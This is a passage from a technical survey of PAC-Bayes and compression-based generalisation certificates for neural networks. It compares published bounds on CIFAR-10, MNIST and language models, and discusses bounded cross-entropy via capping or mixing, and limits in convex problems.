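The posterior also stayed close to the prior in that experiment, with a divergence of only about 15 nats. The prior network already had a test error of 14.9%. If it had the same error rate on the 15,000 images it had not seen, a plain held-out bound would certify an error of at most about 15.7%. Most of the tightness therefore comes from holding out data. Developers can still use the certificates to compare models and tune a network without a separate validation set, because across more than 600 training runs, networks with smaller certificates tended to have smaller test errors.

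The floored gradient methods of Luo and colleagues come closer to ordinary training, because they don't minimise a bound. Their CIFAR-10 network had nearly 18 million weights, and they stopped training it at a test error of 18%, well above what good networks achieve. Their bound of 19.8% includes 2.3 times the training error on the examples outside the prior's subset, so the error on those examples was at most 8.6%. If it had been higher, the bound would have exceeded 19.8% even with zero divergence.

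In 2025 García-Pérez and colleagues developed a way to include the certificate in the training objective, by differentiating through the numerical inversion that computes it. They also developed a method for optimising bounds on the 0–1 loss directly. They describe their bounds as the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks on CIFAR-10, but the two sets of CIFAR-10 results above are earlier.

### Certifying an ordinary network

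Most of these certificates apply to randomised or specially trained networks. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) certifies an ordinary network by comparing it with a surrogate that is easier to certify. If the two networks predict different labels on a fraction $r$ of new inputs, their error rates differ by at most $r$. Estimating $r$ requires fresh inputs but no labels.

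For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.8%, a PAC-Bayes surrogate gave a bound of 28.1% at 99% confidence. The surrogate's own bound was 14.0%, and its disagreement with the ResNet18 contributed the rest. The best surrogate, a network trained on a random subset of the data and certified on the remainder, gave a bound of 17.4%. Its guarantee is a held-out bound and has no divergence term.

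| Work | Data and network | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | two-class MNIST, one hidden layer | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, data-free prior | MNIST, convolutional | 5.1% | 21.7% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, prior from half the data | MNIST, convolutional | 1.0% | 1.6% as published |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, prior from 70% of the data | CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 14.8% | 16.7% as published |
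| Luo and colleagues | MNIST, convolutional | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| Luo and colleagues | CIFAR-10, SimpleNet | 18% | 19.8% |
| Bazinet and colleagues, PAC-Bayes surrogate | MNIST, convolutional | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Bazinet and colleagues, PAC-Bayes surrogate | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 5.8% | 28.1% |

Bazinet and colleagues set aside 9,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure disagreement. If those images were labelled and the ResNet18 had the same error rate on them as on the test set, a direct held-out bound would put its error below about 6.6%. Their method is worth using when unlabelled data are plentiful and labels are expensive.

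### Making cross-entropy bounded

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues replace every probability below $10^{-5}$ by $10^{-5}$, which caps the cross-entropy at 11.5 nats. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, who applied compression bounds to language models, instead mix the model's predictions with a uniform distribution. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a mixing weight $a$, the new prediction is

$$q_a(y)=(1-a)\,q(y)+\frac aV\ge\frac aV,\qquad\text{so}\qquad -\ln q_a(y)\le\ln\frac Va.$$

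GPT-2 has $V=50{,}257$. With $a=0.01$, the loss is at most 15.4 nats, and mixing adds at most $\ln(1/0.99)\approx0.01$ nats to the loss on any token. The sub-Gaussian parameter is half the range, or 7.7. Suppose the running example's 50,000 examples are independent documents, each scored by its average loss per token. The bound on the gap is then $15.4\times0.224\approx3.45$ nats. A training loss of 3 nats gives a certificate of about 6.5 nats, which is better than the 10.8 nats of uniform guessing but more than twice the training loss. In perplexity, the exponential of the loss, the certificate is about 630 and the training value is about 20.

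A larger $a$ narrows the range but makes the predictions worse. The gap bound plus the worst-case increase in loss from mixing is smallest when $a$ equals the square-root factor, here 0.22, which gives a total of 2.95 nats instead of 3.46. The user has to fix $a$ in advance or choose it from a grid.

The larger range of this cross-entropy multiplies $s$ by about 15 compared with error rates, which loosens the bound as much as multiplying the divergence by 240. A moment assumption could give a tighter bound. If the unmixed loss per document has mean 3 and standard deviation 1 under the posterior, its second moment is 10, and the one-sided bound on the gap is 1.41 nats. But the user has to justify that moment for unseen documents, whereas the cap holds by construction.

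Assuming that an uncapped loss is sub-Gaussian can give even worse results. *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* tried to train a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 by minimising such a bound. The bound stayed at about 5.17, above the untrained network's test loss of 2.30. A version based on the cumulant generating function stayed at 5.08.

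### What the substitute loss leaves out

The guarantee remains valid when the certified loss differs from the training loss, but it covers less. An error-rate certificate does not reflect the classifier's confidence, so a classifier that gives the right class a probability of 40% on its mistakes gets the same certificate as one that gives it a probability of one in a billion. This certificate is not enough for a user who acts on the predicted probabilities.

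Bounding the error through cross-entropy also gives a looser certificate than bounding it directly. When a classifier picks the wrong class, it gives the right class probability at most 1/2, so the loss is at least $\ln2$. The error rate is therefore at most the cross-entropy divided by $\ln2$. For one CIFAR-10 network, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues certified a capped cross-entropy of about 0.87 nats, which implies an error bound of 126%, while their direct certificate was 18.1%.

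Capping and mixing also certify different things. Capped probabilities can add up to more than 1, so the capped loss need not be the cross-entropy of any real predictor. The mixture is a real predictor, but the certificate covers only the mixture, and the original model's cross-entropy on new data could still be infinite. Deploying the mixture instead doesn't work for text generation, because it draws one token in a hundred uniformly from the vocabulary at $a=0.01$, and more than one in five at $a=0.22$.

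If the developer also trains on the capped loss, the model may perform worse. *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* reports that clipping the loss before training can hurt performance.

### Language models

A language model has far too many weights for a Gaussian comparison of the kind that works on MNIST, unless training moves them very little. Compression takes another route. If the trained model, or its difference from a public pre-trained model, fits into $C$ bits, a prior that favours short descriptions gives a divergence of at most about

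$$C\ln2+2\ln C.$$

This prior is discrete, so the bound applies to a single deterministic model. The difficulty is making $C$ small without ruining the model.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) obtained non-vacuous bounds for Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. They trained a teacher with reinforcement learning, then trained a student to imitate it by changing only a small vector of numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy and was on average 14,796 times more compressible. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the certified accuracy was 6–11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9–51 points above the base model's.

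The bound's penalty for generalising over prompts was 7–8 percentage points in three of the four domains. For the 456,285 mathematics problems, a penalty of 7.5 points corresponds to a divergence of about 5,100 nats. Dziugaite and Roy found almost the same divergence for a small MNIST network, but with an eighth as many examples. Standard low-rank fine-tuning, without the extreme compression, gave only vacuous bounds.

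The certified score is again simpler than the training reward. For database queries, training penalised malformed answers more than wrong ones, but the main certificate counts both as failures. A held-out test also gives a much tighter bound. With 4,096 fresh prompts and one answer to each, Hoeffding's inequality shows with 95% confidence that the true accuracy is at most 2 points below the measured accuracy. This test also works for the uncompressed teacher.

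Certificates for predicting general text are much weaker. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the number of active features in a learned dictionary instead of the number of weights. For GPT-2 Small, the certificate was 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. For Gemma-2B, the corresponding figures were 13.60, 17.97 and 6.43. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the GPT-2 certificate rose to 20.11 bits and became vacuous. The wide range of the loss and the complexity term both contribute to these gaps, so reducing the range alone would not make the certificates tight.

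Tuning only the prompt leaves the weights unchanged, but the bound still depends on the prior. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that uninformative priors over prompts can give vacuous bounds when data are scarce. A uniform prior over 50-token prompts from GPT-2's vocabulary gives a divergence of 541 nats, so with 100 labelled examples the bound on the error gap is 1.65. If the prior is a language model and the divergence is 3 nats per token, the bound falls to 0.88. The loss here is bounded, so these bounds are loose because of the divergence rather than the tail assumption.

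### The divergence at network scale

Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, studies a certificate based on the flatness of the minimum. The posterior is a Gaussian around the final weights whose variance in each direction is inversely proportional to the curvature $\lambda_i$. The prior is an isotropic Gaussian that does not depend on the data. Even with the best prior variance, the divergence is at least

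$$\frac d2\ln\frac{\mathrm{AM}}{\mathrm{GM}},$$

where AM and GM are the arithmetic and geometric means of the $1/\lambda_i$. For 1.47 million weights and 50,000 examples, the bound can be non-vacuous only if this ratio is below 1.15.

That spectrum is very flat. If half of the directions had three times the curvature of the other half, the ratio would be 1.155, the divergence would be at least 106,000 nats and the bound would exceed 1. In a trained image classifier, Balsubramani measured leading curvatures from 0.3 to 81. Every endpoint also had directions of negative curvature, along which this posterior is undefined.

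Dziugaite and Roy used an isotropic prior too, centred on the initial weights, and got a non-vacuous bound. The difference lies in the posterior. Theirs could keep roughly the prior's variance in directions that hardly affect the loss, and those directions then cost almost nothing. Balsubramani's own free-energy calculation leads to a similar posterior, with variance

$$\frac{1}{\beta\lambda_i+\tau^{-2}},$$

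where $\tau^2$ is the prior variance and $\beta$ sets the weight on the training loss. If $\beta\tau^2\lambda_i$ is 0.01 for half of the directions and 0.03 for the rest, the curvatures again differ by a factor of three, but the variances contribute only about 180 nats. The distance between the means adds its own term, and the extra noise may raise the training loss. So the result rules out one natural flatness certificate, and isotropic priors remain usable if the network tolerates enough noise.

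### Limits in convex problems

Information-theoretic bounds can fail even for well-behaved losses. In stochastic convex optimisation, the aim is to minimise the average of a convex loss using a sample. In 2023, Mahdi Haghifam and colleagues, and separately Roi Livni, found such problems with bounded domains and bounded gradients where these bounds do not shrink as the dataset grows. According to Peng and colleagues, the result covers gradient descent and, on some problems, any accurate learner.

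An accurate learner may have to retain a lot of information about its training set. If the mutual information between the weights and the training set is one nat per example, the classical bound for losses in $[0,1]$ is $\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.71$ at every sample size, even if the true generalisation gap goes to zero. Neither a tail assumption nor a better prior can help, because the loss is already bounded and the mutual information is already the average divergence under the best possible prior.

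The virtual-noise bound of Peng and colleagues avoids the obstacle for gradient descent, because weights that memorise much can be close to weights that memorise little. But the bound holds only on average over datasets.
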